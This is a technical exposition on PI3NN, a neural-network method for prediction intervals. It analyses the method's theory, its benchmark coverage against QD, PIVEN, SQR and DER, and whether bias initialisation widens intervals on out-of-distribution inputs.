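PI3NN does not require an assumption about the shape of the noise distribution, because it sets the multiplier by counting the data points that fall outside the bound. At high targets, that count is small. With 1,000 points and a 99% target, only five points may lie above the upper bound, so α depends on the few largest ratios. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly with heavy-tailed noise, for which an accurate tail quantile may require more data than is practical to collect.

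### Lemma 1 and noise that varies with the input

The theoretical basis of the method is Lemma 1. For any coverage target T, there is exactly one α for which

median of y at x + α · (average upward residual)

equals the true upper bound at every x. The true upper bound here is the value that y exceeds with probability (1 − T)/2. A matching result holds for the lower bound.

The proof assumes that the noise does not depend on x. The true upper bound then lies the same distance above the median at every input, and the average upward residual is also the same everywhere. Dividing the first constant by the second gives α. (In Liu and colleagues' formula, the average counts points below the median as zeros, which halves it and doubles the multiplier for normal noise to 4.12. The network u trains only on points above the curve, and step 4 absorbs the difference.)

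Under this assumption, however, two constants could replace u and l. The residual networks are useful only when the noise varies with x, and the lemma does not cover that case. Liu and colleagues write that they made the assumption only to simplify the proof and that the method applies to other forms of noise, but whether it does depends on how the noise varies.

Suppose that only its scale does:

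y = f(x) + s(x) · e,

where e has the same distribution at every input. Statisticians call this a location-scale model, and *The independence process in conditional quantile location-scale models* (2016) uses it to estimate quantile curves. If e is normal, then at an input with s(x) = 1 the average upward residual is 0.80 and the 90% upper bound lies 1.64 above the median. At an input with s(x) = 3, both distances are three times as large. The ratio is 2.06 in both places, so a single α still works and the lemma's argument goes through.

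Step 2 fits this extension less well because it moves f by the same amount everywhere, while the gap between the mean and median of skewed noise varies with the noise's scale. Suppose the noise is exponential, with a mean of 1 at half the inputs and 3 at the other half. With perfectly trained networks and a 90% target, about 5.7% of the low-noise points and 4.3% of the high-noise points would lie above the upper bound, instead of 5% of each. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification of machine learning models to improve streamflow prediction*, leave out the shift and measure the residuals from f itself. This removes the error because distances from the mean also grow in proportion to s(x).

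If the shape of the noise varies between inputs, no single multiplier gives the right coverage at all of them. Suppose the noise is normal at half the inputs and exponential above the median at the other half, with equal average upward residuals. For a 99% target, the correct multipliers from the table are 3.23 for the normal half and 4.61 for the exponential half. Counting over all points gives about 3.99, which leaves roughly 0.07% of the normal points and 0.92% of the exponential ones above the upper bound, instead of the intended 0.5% of each. The count makes coverage correct on average over the training points whatever the noise looks like, but not at each input.

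### Several coverage targets without crossing or retraining

QD and PIVEN must be retrained for each coverage target, and the separately trained bounds may cross, so that part of a 95% interval lies outside the 99% interval for the same input. PI3NN's networks do not depend on the target, so a new target requires only new multipliers. In the streamflow study, training the two residual networks took 10 to 20 seconds, and finding the multipliers took less than one second.

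The intervals also cannot cross (Theorem 1). A higher coverage target allows fewer points above the upper bound, and the number above it can only fall as α grows, so the higher target needs a larger α. Since u is the same for every target and never negative, a larger α raises the upper bound at every input, including inputs far from the data. By the same reasoning, a higher target lowers the lower bound. An upper bound also cannot drop below its own lower bound, because both start from the same curve and move apart.

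The upper bounds for different targets coincide where u(x) is exactly zero, instead of being strictly ordered. With 1,000 points, targets of 95% and 95.1% both allow 25 points outside on each side, so the two targets are indistinguishable on this data. Correctly ordered intervals can still be too wide or too narrow.

Fitting a centre, a scale and then one multiplier per quantile predates PI3NN. *Solution to the Non-Monotonicity and Crossing Problems in Quantile Regression* (2021) describes restricted regression quantiles, an established method of this kind for straight-line models. This method fits the median, regresses the absolute residuals on the inputs to get a scale, and then finds a multiplier for each quantile. PI3NN uses networks instead of lines, and separate scales above and below the curve. A straight-line scale can become negative at some inputs, which would reverse the order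 of the quantiles there. PI3NN prevents this by taking the absolute value of each scale.

### The comparison on nine datasets

Liu and colleagues tested PI3NN with a 95% coverage target on nine of the ten benchmark datasets from the previous section, all except the song data. They compared it with QD, PIVEN, simultaneous quantile regression (SQR) and deep evidential regression (DER). SQR trains one network to output any requested quantile. DER assumes normal noise and trains a network to output the parameters of a distribution over that noise's mean and variance.

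Every method used a network with one hidden layer, in three sizes. Each size was tested on three random splits of the data into 90% training and 10% test. QD and PIVEN also ran with three values for each of two parameters of their own. Each result is an average over five runs. The table gives mean test coverage across all settings, with the result furthest from 95% in brackets.

| Dataset | PI3NN | QD | PIVEN | SQR | DER |
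|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 95% (88%) | 85% (69%) | 83% (51%) | 76% (39%) | 87% (80%) |
| Concrete | 94% (89%) | 84% (66%) | 83% (50%) | 83% (52%) | 100% (100%) |
| Energy | 95% (87%) | 87% (78%) | 82% (67%) | 83% (58%) | 98% (100%) |
| Kin8nm | 94% (93%) | 91% (86%) | 87% (82%) | 86% (56%) | 100% (100%) |
| Naval | 95% (94%) | 94% (59%) | 94% (91%) | 87% (54%) | 100% (100%) |
| Power plant | 95% (96%) | 94% (92%) | 94% (90%) | 88% (56%) | 100% (100%) |
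| Protein | 95% (94%) | 93% (90%) | 91% (88%) | 87% (51%) | 100% (100%) |
| Wine | 95% (91%) | 90% (83%) | 82% (68%) | 85% (42%) | 98% (100%) |
| Yacht | 95% (90%) | 93% (71%) | 88% (52%) | 82% (48%) | 83% (61%) |

PI3NN's mean coverage was within a percentage point of the target on every dataset. The standard deviation of its coverage across settings was at most 3 points, compared with up to 6 for QD, 8 for PIVEN and 17 for SQR. PI3NN's largest standard deviation was on the Boston data, where chance would produce about that much variation in a test set of some 50 houses. DER's intervals usually covered nearly all the test points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its assumption of normally distributed noise.

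The worst cases exaggerate the differences somewhat, because PI3NN had nine combinations of network size and split while QD and PIVEN had 81 each, and the worst of 81 results tends to be more extreme than the worst of nine. The means do not have this problem. QD also did worse here than in Pearce and colleagues' benchmark, where it covered at least 92% on every dataset. They tuned QD for each dataset and used ensembles, which probably explains much of the gap.

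With its best setting, QD reached 94% or 95% coverage on eight datasets and 93% on the yacht data. So the table mainly measures how much coverage falls when the user does not find a good setting. This matters in practice because Liu and colleagues identified the best settings from test coverage, which a user does not have when choosing.

They compared widths only between methods whose best settings reached similar coverage.

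| Dataset | PI3NN | QD | PIVEN | SQR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Concrete | 0.31 | 0.22 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Energy | 0.17 | 0.23 | – | – | – |
| Kin8nm | 0.26 | 0.44 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Naval | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.99 | – |
| Power plant | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.55 | – |
| Protein | 0.80 | 0.80 | – | 0.83 | – |
| Wine | 0.47 | 0.42 | – | 0.52 | – |
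| Yacht | 0.05 | – | – | 0.66 | – |

Liu and colleagues credit PI3NN with the smallest mean width on seven datasets, but three of these are ties with QD, and on the yacht data SQR was the only competitor left. On concrete, PI3NN's intervals were 41% wider than QD's. QD's width of 0.97 on the naval data looks like a training failure, because Pearce and colleagues got some of their narrowest intervals on the same data. Liu and colleagues trained QD for at most 300 passes through that data and PIVEN for up to 1,000.

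The experiment scores methods mainly on coverage, which favours PI3NN. PI3NN's last step scales its intervals to the target coverage on the training data, however well or badly the networks have trained, whereas QD and PIVEN only have a penalty that pushes coverage towards the target. Scaling the QD and PIVEN intervals in the same way would have separated the effect of this step from that of the three networks, but Liu and colleagues did not try this. PI3NN, however, does not directly push for narrow intervals. Like quantile regression, it fixes the share of points above and below the interval, so it does not look for the shortest one.

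### Coverage on data the multipliers have not seen

The count in step 4 uses the same points that trained the networks, so overfitting leads to multipliers that are too small for new data. If f's residuals are 20% smaller on the training points than on new data, and the noise is normal, an interval that covers 90% of the training points covers only 81% of new ones. If the training residuals are half the size, coverage of new points falls to 59%.

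The residual networks can overfit too. If u memorises each point's upward residual, every ratio in step 4 is close to 1, and so is α. When the noise is roughly normal, a multiplier far below 2 for a 90% target therefore suggests overfitting. Liu and colleagues rely on weight penalties to prevent this. Conformal calibration would instead set the multipliers on held-out data.

The streamflow study used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes the preceding weeks day by day, to predict the daily flow of streams from weather records. The residual networks take the LSTM's internal state as input. In the Quigley catchment in Colorado, the 90% intervals covered 89% of the training days but only about 74% of the days in the test year. The flow predictions remained accurate, and the intervals were about as wide as in training, so their width did not reveal the shortfall. Liu and colleagues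 point out that PI3NN guarantees exact coverage only for the training data. For a stream in Tennessee with ten years of training data, coverage was 85% in one of the four test years.

Independent comparisons are scarce. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's record of Liu and colleagues' original paper lists nine Scopus citations. In *SEF*, Aretos and Sotiropoulos (2024) compared PI3NN and PIVEN with their own method, which trains one network on the targets and two more on the targets shifted up and down by a constant. They targeted 95% coverage with all three methods and tested them only on data from the training distribution.

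Their first test used a sine curve with five levels of normally distributed noise. PI3NN covered 95.2% on average, close to the target, but its mean width was 64% of the range of the target values, against 40% for PIVEN and 28% for SEF. PI3NN's width did not follow the noise level. It rose from 18% of the range at the lowest level to 87% at the next, then fell to 52% at the fourth. A single interval containing 95% of all the target values, regardless of input, would also span about 87% of the range. The network f therefore probably failed to learn the curve in some runs, and the multipliers widened the intervals until they still reached the coverage target.

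In the second test, the noise grew steadily with the input, which is the location-scale case that should suit PI3NN. Aretos and Sotiropoulos divided 500 points into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the others. PI3NN covered 92.0% of the test points on average, PIVEN 91.2% and SEF 95.4%. Their mean widths were 50%, 42% and 47% of the range, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. SEF's figures need caution because, in related runs on the same data, its intervals averaged about 12 units in width, although its construction implies about 68. PI3NN's shortfall of three points is larger than chance would normally produce with 500 test points, and is consistent with its multipliers being set on the training data. On the worst of the ten parts, PI3NN covered 82%.

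## Starting from wide intervals: how the output bias is set and why

Liu and colleagues designed bias initialisation to make PI3NN's intervals widen away from the data, which the method's four steps do not do on their own. The initialisation applies only to the residual networks u and l.

### The procedure

With the feature on, u and l train twice.

1. Train both networks in the ordinary way, from default starting weights, and average each network's output over all the training inputs. Call the averages μᵤ and μₗ.
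2. Set the output bias of u to c · μᵤ and the output bias of l to c · μₗ, with c = 10.
3. Train both networks again on squared error, using the same residuals as before.

In the cubic example from the previous section, ideal residual networks have average outputs of 23.9 and 8.0, so the output biases become 239 and 80. With the multiplier of 2.06 for a 90% target, these give an interval from 164 below the curve to 493 above it. The interval is 657 wide, although a width of 66 would fit the data. Because c multiplies an average output, the relative starting width does not depend on the units, so intervals for flight delays start at ten times their usual width whether the delays are measured in minutes or hours.

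Liu and colleagues do not say whether they reset the other weights to random values before the second training or keep the values learned in the first, but the intervals start wide either way. If the weights are reset, the network adds only small random amounts to its output bias, so its output starts near 10μ. If the learned weights are kept, the output starts, on average, at 11μ minus the old output bias.

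The multipliers are set after the second training, by counting the points outside the interval, so they cancel any extra width that scales u and l by the same factor at every input. If the wide start left u and l twice as large everywhere after training, the multipliers would be half as large and the final intervals would be unchanged. Bias initialisation can therefore widen intervals on unfamiliar inputs only if training shrinks u and l more at the training inputs than elsewhere.

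### The argument for it, premise by premise

Liu and colleagues conclude from three premises that the trained intervals will be wider on OOD inputs than on in-distribution ones, and wider still at greater distances.

A large output bias makes the initial intervals wide at any input a user is likely to try. The bias is a constant, so a bias of 239 adds as much at x = 7 as at x = 0, and the slopes of a freshly initialised network are small by comparison.

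*Training lowers the output only at the training inputs.* This is the doubtful one, because gradient descent also trains the output bias, which acts at every input. The output at x = 7 can therefore fall even though the loss includes the output of u only at training inputs. At the start of the second training in the cubic example, u exceeds its targets by about 215 on average. With plain gradient descent on the mean squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, the value Liu and colleagues list for their PI3NN tests, the first step lowers the output bias by about 4.3, which lowers the output at x = 7 by the same amount. Changes to the hidden units' weights can also affect the output far from the data. A unit that switches on as x increases and is active at the right-hand edge of the data stays active beyond it, so changing its weights also changes the output there. How much width remains far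 from the data depends on how training divides the correction between the output bias and the other weights, which the next section works out.

A ReLU network is continuous, so the interval width cannot jump, but continuity alone does not make the width grow with distance. If the width is 66 at the edge of the data and 657 further out, it must pass through the values in between, though it need not rise steadily. If the second premise fails and the far width has already dropped to 66, continuity does not widen it again.

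The network also needs breakpoints outside the training data, where the slope of the interval width can change. Without them, the width continues along the slope it had at the edge of the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having enough linear pieces in the OOD region. They rely on standard random initialisation to spread the pieces evenly at the start, and on penalties for large weights to stop them from collecting around the training set. They concede that nothing guarantees an even spread after training. The assumption that the pieces start out evenly spread is also questionable, because Sahs and colleagues proved that breakpoints in simple networks are initially scarce away from the origin.

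### The cubic example with the feature on and off

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with the cubic data. They train on inputs between −4 and 4 and plot the intervals between −7 and 7. The intervals widen steadily on both sides of the training range when c = 10, but stay narrow with the default initialization.

The prediction itself is far off in these outer regions. Suppose f follows x³ from x = −4 to x = 4 and continues along the tangent on each side, with a slope of 48. At x = 7 it predicts 208, while the curve has reached 343. The ordinary 90% interval extends 49.3 above the prediction, so the curve leaves it at about x = 5.9. On the left, the interval extends only 16.4 below the prediction, because the negative noise is smaller, and the curve leaves it at about x = −5.1. To contain the curve out to 7 and −7, the upper part would have to be 2.7 times as wide and the lower part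 8.2 times. At the start, the same factor c widens both parts, so the lower part remains narrower even though the error of f is equally large on both sides.

The comparison changes only the initialisation, so the difference between the two plots is good evidence that the large output bias matters on this data. But Liu and colleagues give no widths or coverage figures for the comparison. The data also has a single input, so there are only two directions in which to leave it, and the test inputs go no more than three units beyond its edge. The comparison doesn't show whether the intervals stayed wide because training acts only near the data, which is the second premise, or because the last linear pieces happened to slope upwards.

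### The usual advice is to start at the average

Practitioners commonly set the output bias for a different purpose, to speed up training. *Building makemore Part 3*, a set of notes on a lesson by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quotes his advice to start the final bias at 50 if the target values average 50. *Initializing the Bias in Output Layers* quotes his reason, given for a classifier with unbalanced classes. With a badly chosen bias, the loss falls steeply at first and then flattens out, because the network spends the first few iterations "basically just learning the bias".

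For the residual network u, this advice would mean a starting bias of μᵤ. PI3NN deliberately starts at ten times that value. If the residuals above the curve follow half of a normal distribution, as they do in the cubic example, the mean squared error at the start is about 81.6μᵤ². Of this, 81μᵤ² comes from the constant offset and only 0.6μᵤ² from the scatter of the residuals around their average. Changing only the output bias, from 10μᵤ to μᵤ, would therefore remove 99% of the initial error. Karpathy's remark is a rule of thumb from experience, but the quick early correction he describes would narrow PI3NN's intervals at every input, familiar or not.

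### Wide starts in QD and PIVEN

Networks trained with the QD and PIVEN losses also tend to start with wide intervals. In their benchmark runs of both methods, Liu and colleagues set the output bias to 3 for the upper bound and −3 for the lower. For PIVEN, they took these values from the original code. Pearce and colleagues do not mention starting biases in the paper that introduced QD. Simhayev and colleagues used 5 and −5 when estimating age from photographs of faces, and 2 and −2 for X-rays of children's hands, but do not explain either choice.

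The loss may explain why the biases start wide. With default biases, both bounds start near zero, so the intervals are very narrow and miss most targets by distances at which the softened coverage penalty is almost flat. Bounds at 3 and −3 contain 99.7% of targets that follow a standard normal distribution. Coverage then exceeds the required 95% and the penalty is close to zero, so the width term narrows the intervals until some targets fall outside. These targets are close to the bounds, where the penalty has a usable slope. Starting wide therefore helps the network learn intervals at the training inputs, but has no stated connection with OOD inputs.

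PI3NN's factor of 10 is relative to the output of networks that have already learned from the inputs, so it is fairer to compare these starting intervals with the width after training too. They look modest beside that factor when compared with the best 95% interval for a network that ignores its input. For standardised normal targets, that interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and is 3.92 wide, so a start at 3 and −3, which is 6 wide, is about 1.5 times as wide.

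| Method and data | Starting biases | Starting width | Multiple of 3.92 | Multiple of trained width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QD, ten benchmarks | 3, −3 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.4 (song year) to 35 (yacht) |
| PIVEN, ten benchmarks | 3, −3 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 (song year) to 35 (yacht) |
| PIVEN, faces | 5, −5 | 10 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| PIVEN, hand X-rays | 2, −2 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The trained widths come from Pearce and colleagues and Simhayev and colleagues, and the benchmark rows assume that both groups used the same biases as Liu and colleagues. If so, QD and PIVEN started at more than ten times their final width on the energy, naval and yacht data, where the inputs predict the target well. The starting intervals may have been even wider, relative to the range of the targets, in Liu and colleagues' runs. They report a mean QD width of 0.26 on the Boston data, where Pearce and colleagues found 1.16, which suggests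 that the two groups scaled the targets differently. If Liu and colleagues scaled the targets to run from 0 to 1, a starting width of 6 would be six times the range.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that neither QD nor PIVEN flagged OOD inputs in their tests. A wide start is apparently not sufficient for OOD detection, but the evidence is thin. The benchmark runs, for which the appendix lists biases of 3 and −3, contained no OOD inputs. The test on flight delays did contain them, and for that test the appendix lists biases of 2 and −2 for PIVEN but no biases for QD. For the test on an artificial function of ten inputs, it lists no biases for either method. Liu and colleagues began their tuning from the settings that the original authors suggested, so the networks may have started wide there too, but the paper does not confirm it. The only documented wide start in an OOD test is therefore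 PIVEN's on the flight data. If the delays were standardised, that starting interval was barely wider than the interval of a network that ignores its input.

The tests cannot separate the effect of the starting bias from the effects of other differences between the methods. The QD loss directly penalizes wide intervals, and lowering the upper output bias by one unit narrows every interval by one unit, so changing this bias is an easy way to reduce the loss. PI3NN's residual networks have no width term in their loss. They also trained for up to 50,000 passes through the flight data, compared with 50 for QD and up to 500 for PIVEN. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues call some of PIVEN's published results on OOD inputs promising but say the mechanism behind them is unclear.

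### The choice of c

Liu and colleagues describe c only as a large number. Their paper compares c = 10 with the default start, but reports no test of other values and gives no rule for choosing c from the data.

The choice of c could strongly affect OOD detection. Suppose that a tenth of the initial excess survives at some OOD input, and that the networks fit the training data equally well whatever the value of c. With c = 10, the excess falls from 9μ to 0.9μ, so the interval there ends up about 1.9 times the usual width. With c = 50, the excess falls from 49μ to 4.9μ, and the interval ends up 5.9 times the usual width. A threshold of three times the usual width would therefore flag the input only with c = 50, even though the data, the input and the coverage target are the same in both cases.

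A larger c also has a drawback, because training starts further from the solution. If training stops before u and l have come down fully, some excess remains at the training inputs too. The multipliers then shrink to compensate, which narrows all the intervals and removes part of the extra width on OOD inputs that the larger c was meant to provide.

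## When the initial width survives training

Liu and colleagues give only a verbal argument that intervals that start wide stay wide far from the training data. In a simplified model, one can calculate exactly how gradient descent divides its correction between the output bias and the other weights, and therefore how much of the initial width remains.

### A simplified derivation

Treat the hidden layer as fixed, so that every input x has a fixed list of features φ(x), the outputs of the hidden units. Training changes only the output weights w and the output bias b in

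u(x) = b + w · φ(x),

by gradient descent on squared error until the loss stops falling. PI3NN's absolute value comes in later.

Compare two copies of this network that start with the same weights, except that the second copy's output bias is larger by E. At the start, their outputs differ by E at every input. When a copy has an error at a training input x′, gradient descent changes b in proportion to the error and w in proportion to the error times φ(x′). The output at another input x then moves in proportion to

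k(x, x′) = 1 + φ(x) · φ(x′).

The 1 comes from the output bias and is the same for every x. The other term, which comes from the output weights, is large when the same hidden units are strongly active at both inputs, and zero when the features are orthogonal, such as when no unit is active at both.

Suppose both copies can fit the training targets exactly. The difference between them then falls from E to 0 at every training input. It falls through a sum of corrections, one per training input, each proportional to k(x, xᵢ). Solving for the size of each correction leaves

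excess at x = E · [1 − k(x, X) K⁻¹ **1**],

where K is the table of k for all pairs of training inputs, k(x, X) is the list of k between x and each training input, and **1** is a list of ones.

The product k(x, X) K⁻¹ **1** is the output at x of a model that starts from zero and learns to output 1 at every training input. None of the excess width survives at x if this output is 1, and all of it survives if the output is 0. The initial width therefore survives where a network trained to output a constant at the training inputs does not output the same constant at x.

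### One training point, then more

Suppose there is one training point, and its features have a squared length of 9, so that k between the point and itself is 10. The target is m, the output weights start at zero, and the output bias starts at 10m, as with c = 10. Training has to lower the output by 9m. The output bias contributes a tenth of this correction, or 0.9m, and the output weights contribute the other 8.1m.

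At an input with orthogonal features, training changes the output only through the output bias, so the output stays at 9.1m. Bias initialisation is meant to produce this behaviour.

The result is different along the feature direction of the training point, where an input's features are t times those of the training point and its output is (9.1 − 8.1t)m. The output equals m at t = 1 and falls to zero at t = 1.12, about 12% beyond the point. PI3NN's absolute value then makes the output rise again, to m at t = 1.25 and 7.1m at t = 2. The interval is therefore narrower just beyond the training point than at the point itself. The output is large at t = 2 because the correction overshot zero and the absolute value reversed the sign, not because the initial width survived. With c = 50, the output reaches zero only 2% beyond the point, so the narrow stretch is shorter but closer to the data.

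Suppose a second training point has the same target m and features in the same direction as the first, but twice as long. The output along this direction is a straight line in t and must equal m at two values of t, so it equals m at every t. At t = 0 the output is just the output bias, so the bias must also be m. The second point therefore removes all the excess along its own direction and, because every input shares the output bias, at inputs with orthogonal features too.

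Training points with different features reduce the excess more slowly. If n training points have mutually orthogonal features with a squared length of 9, the share of the excess left at an input orthogonal to all of them is 9/(9 + n), which is 90% for one point, 47% for ten and 8% for a hundred.

### Which hidden units can take over from the bias

With many noisy training points, the network usually cannot fit every target exactly. Comparing the two copies still works because their difference trains as if every target were zero. Some excess survives at convergence only if a weighted sum of the hidden units has the same nonzero value at every training input. That sum can then cancel part of the output bias during training, leaving the rest high.

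As an example, three small ReLU networks, each with a single input, are trained on inputs between −4 and 4. Every target is m, the output weights start at zero and the output bias starts at 10m.

| Hidden units | Final output bias | Output at −12 | At −7 | From −4 to 4 | At 7 | At 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x + 5) | m | m | m | m | m | m |
| max(0, x + 5) and max(0, x + 4) | 4m | 4m | 4m | m | m | m |
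| max(0, x + 5) and max(0, 5 − x) | 9.8m | 5.2m | 0.8m | m | 0.8m | 5.2m |

In the network with one hidden unit, no multiple of that unit is constant over the data, so the output bias has to lose all of its initial excess. In the next network, the two units differ by exactly 1 at every training input, and training uses this difference to cancel a third of the initial excess. Both units are off to the left of −5, so the output there is just the output bias, 4m. To the right, both units stay on and their difference still cancels the excess left in the bias, so the output never rises.

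The hidden units in the last row add up to 10 throughout the data, which lets the output bias keep 98% of its excess. But their sum grows outside the data and cancels more of the bias, so the output at −7 and 7 is lower than in the data. A high output bias after training is therefore not enough to widen the interval outside the data, because the hidden units that offset it must also switch off there.

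The condition is hard to meet for networks like those of Liu and colleagues. In their test on an artificial function of ten inputs, each residual network had 100 hidden units and about 2,500 training points. A weighted sum of 100 units is unlikely to be constant over 2,500 scattered points unless several units are active at all of them. The simplified model therefore predicts that, at full convergence, little or no excess would remain anywhere, whatever the value of c.

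### Stopping time and weight penalties

Full convergence can take a long time. Suppose the second training point is close to the first, with features 1.1 times as long as the first point's instead of twice as long. The two points still determine the output bias, but only through the small difference between them. With gradient descent on the mean squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, the outputs at the training points are 1.4m and 0.6m after 100 steps, near the target m. The output at an orthogonal input is still 9.1m, and it then falls slowly over tens of thousands of steps.

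A penalty on large weights has a similar effect even with a single training point. The penalty adds λ times the squared length of w to the loss. The loss then curves upward in any direction that changes w because of the penalty, and in the direction that changes only b because of the fit, so it has exactly one minimum. Gradient descent ends there from any start. With one training point, the minimum is b = m and w = 0, which fits the target at no penalty and gives an output of m everywhere. The table shows the output at an orthogonal input, with λ = 0.02 in the last column.

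| Steps | One point, no penalty | Two close points, no penalty | One point, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10m | 10m | 10m |
| 100 | 9.1m | 9.1m | 9.1m |
| 3,000 | 9.1m | 8.2m | 8.2m |
| 50,000 | 9.1m | 2.0m | 2.1m |
| 200,000 | 9.1m | 1.0m | 1.0m |

A user who trains longer to improve the fit may lose the OOD signal without noticing, because the intervals at familiar inputs hardly change.

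Liu and colleagues rely on weight penalties to keep the network's linear pieces spread out, though they concede that nothing guarantees this. Penalties may have this effect, but the simplified model cannot test it because it keeps the breakpoints fixed. A penalty on the output weights also removes the reason for the wide start, so the two effects work against each other. In the flight-delay test, they set both weight penalties to 0.02 and trained for up to 50,000 passes, the same values as in the lower part of the last column. They still measured wider intervals on unfamiliar flights, as the next section reports. Training may have stopped early, or the hidden weights, which the simplified model also keeps fixed, may have made the difference.

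Recent experiments on image classifiers consistently show that how much a trained network still depends on its initial weights varies with the training method. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes left this gap essentially unchanged.

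Two changes removed most of the gap. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each parameter to its recent gradients, reduced it from 26.5 to 4.3 percentage points. An L2 penalty, the squared penalty used above, removed the gap once the penalty's strength multiplied by the sum of all the learning rates was large enough. The gap was 17.4 points when this product was about 0.94, and below one point when it was about 4.7.

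For PI3NN's flight test, the same product is at least 10 if training ran for all 50,000 passes (0.02 × 0.01 × 50,000), and that test also used Adam. The ten-input test used plain stochastic gradient descent for up to 3,000 passes, and its listed settings include no penalty. These results suggest that the initial width was more likely to survive in the ten-input test. The comparison is loose because Das and colleagues studied classifiers with normalisation layers and varied the weights, and they say they did not study starting biases.

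### When the hidden weights train too

Very wide networks behave much like the simplified model. Each weight moves so little during training that the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights stay almost constant. These derivatives serve as the features, and their inner products form the neural tangent kernel, which replaces k.

For such networks, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, proved a general form of the excess formula that covers any initial output, constant or not. The part that survives training is the initial output minus the same network's fit to it. That fit starts from zero and uses only the training inputs. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 5,000 units on ten points of a sine curve, and one with a single layer of 100,000 units on 400 Boston house prices. The formula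 predicted the trained outputs well in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues treat the surviving part of the initial output as an error and recommend starting from an output of zero. Two of their findings also suggest that a wide initial interval may not survive training. The surviving part shrinks towards zero as the training set grows, and it consists mainly of the rapid variations in the initial output, because networks fit slowly varying functions most easily. A constant does not vary, so it is about the easiest initial output for training to remove. However, their results apply to the bounded region that the training data comes from, and a network can fit a constant there and still depart from it further out.

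Some evidence supports the hope that the surviving part grows with distance from the training data. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained 300 simplified networks with 512 hidden units on points arranged as a star in a plane. They isolated the disagreement caused by the networks' different initial outputs and found that it increased with distance from the points. But those initial outputs were random functions that varied across the plane, whereas PI3NN adds the same constant everywhere, which training can remove more easily.

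An unfamiliar input can have features similar to those of the training data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) examines the derivative features of a network trained on handwritten digits. Some digits absent from training, such as 7, did not form a cluster separate from similar-looking digits the network had seen, such as 1. If an OOD input shares its features with training inputs, training removes the excess width at that input too.

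PI3NN's networks are also too small for the theory of very wide networks, which assumes more parameters than training points. With ten inputs and 100 hidden units, a residual network has 1,201 parameters for about 2,500 points. In the flight test it has 801 parameters for about 9,000 points. In networks this small, the hidden weights may move substantially, shifting their breakpoints, and no formula gives the result of training.

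A single comparison of a wide and an ordinary start is hard to interpret. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that even tiny disturbances early in training reliably send otherwise identical networks to different solutions, although this sensitivity fades quickly as training proceeds. Raising the output bias tenfold is a large disturbance at the very start. Wider intervals far from the data could therefore come from a different arrangement of breakpoints, and only repeated runs can show whether the widening is consistent.

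### Straight lines beyond the data

Far from the data, the slope of the last linear segment affects the interval's width more than any constant that survives training. Xu and colleagues proved that wide ReLU networks become linear there, and that the difference between the slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/distance.

Any excess that survives training adds the same amount at every distance along such a line, while the slope's contribution grows with distance. Suppose that in the cubic example the upper residual network u outputs 23.9 at x = 4 and continues with a slope of −10. Its output reaches zero at x = 6.4, where the upper half of the interval has no width. The absolute value of the output then rises, returning to 23.9 at x = 8.8. With a slope of +10, the interval would widen from the start. So with any nonzero slope, PI3NN's intervals eventually widen, even from an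 ordinary initialization. But they may narrow first, and the data does not determine how far out that happens.

The directions that the training inputs cover also matter. Wide ReLU networks extrapolate linear functions correctly if the training inputs surround the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input variable fixed in training, or restricted some variables to one sign, the errors outside the training data were much larger. Their theorem covers functions without an added constant, so it does not apply directly to the excess. If constants behave similarly, training removes the excess even far from the training data when that data surrounds the origin, as standardised data usually does. The excess would then survive mainly when an input changes in a way that never occurred in training, for example when a sensor that always gave the same reading gives a different one.

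Other activation functions give different results. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off in both directions. The network's output also levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² is only 9 at the edge of the data. With GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the outputs of 14 of 15 networks grew without limit on both sides. In the other network, every hidden unit switched off towards the left, and the output there returned to the output bias. The initial width survives only if the output returns to the bias in this way, and this network had the worst fit among those of its size.

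In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove that a single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, keeps the expected output of a very wide network bounded however far the input lies from the data. In their experiments, the outputs of ReLU networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off outside the data, while those of networks without it continued in straight lines. Normalisation would therefore stop a slope in the output from outweighing any extra initial width that survives training, but it does not preserve that width.

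### Drift towards the optimal constant solution

Networks behave differently on images and text, which have thousands of input values. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred faces, sketches of objects and reviews by new users. The more easily a simple classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs, the closer the predictions came to the optimal constant solution, which is the single prediction that minimizes the average training loss when the input is ignored.

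They trace this to shrinking features. In a trained network, the features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well with the next layer's weights than those of familiar inputs do, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. In networks trained on digits and small photographs, the biases alone produced an output close to the optimal constant solution. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference from straight-line extrapolation partly to normalisation layers, but Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks without them.

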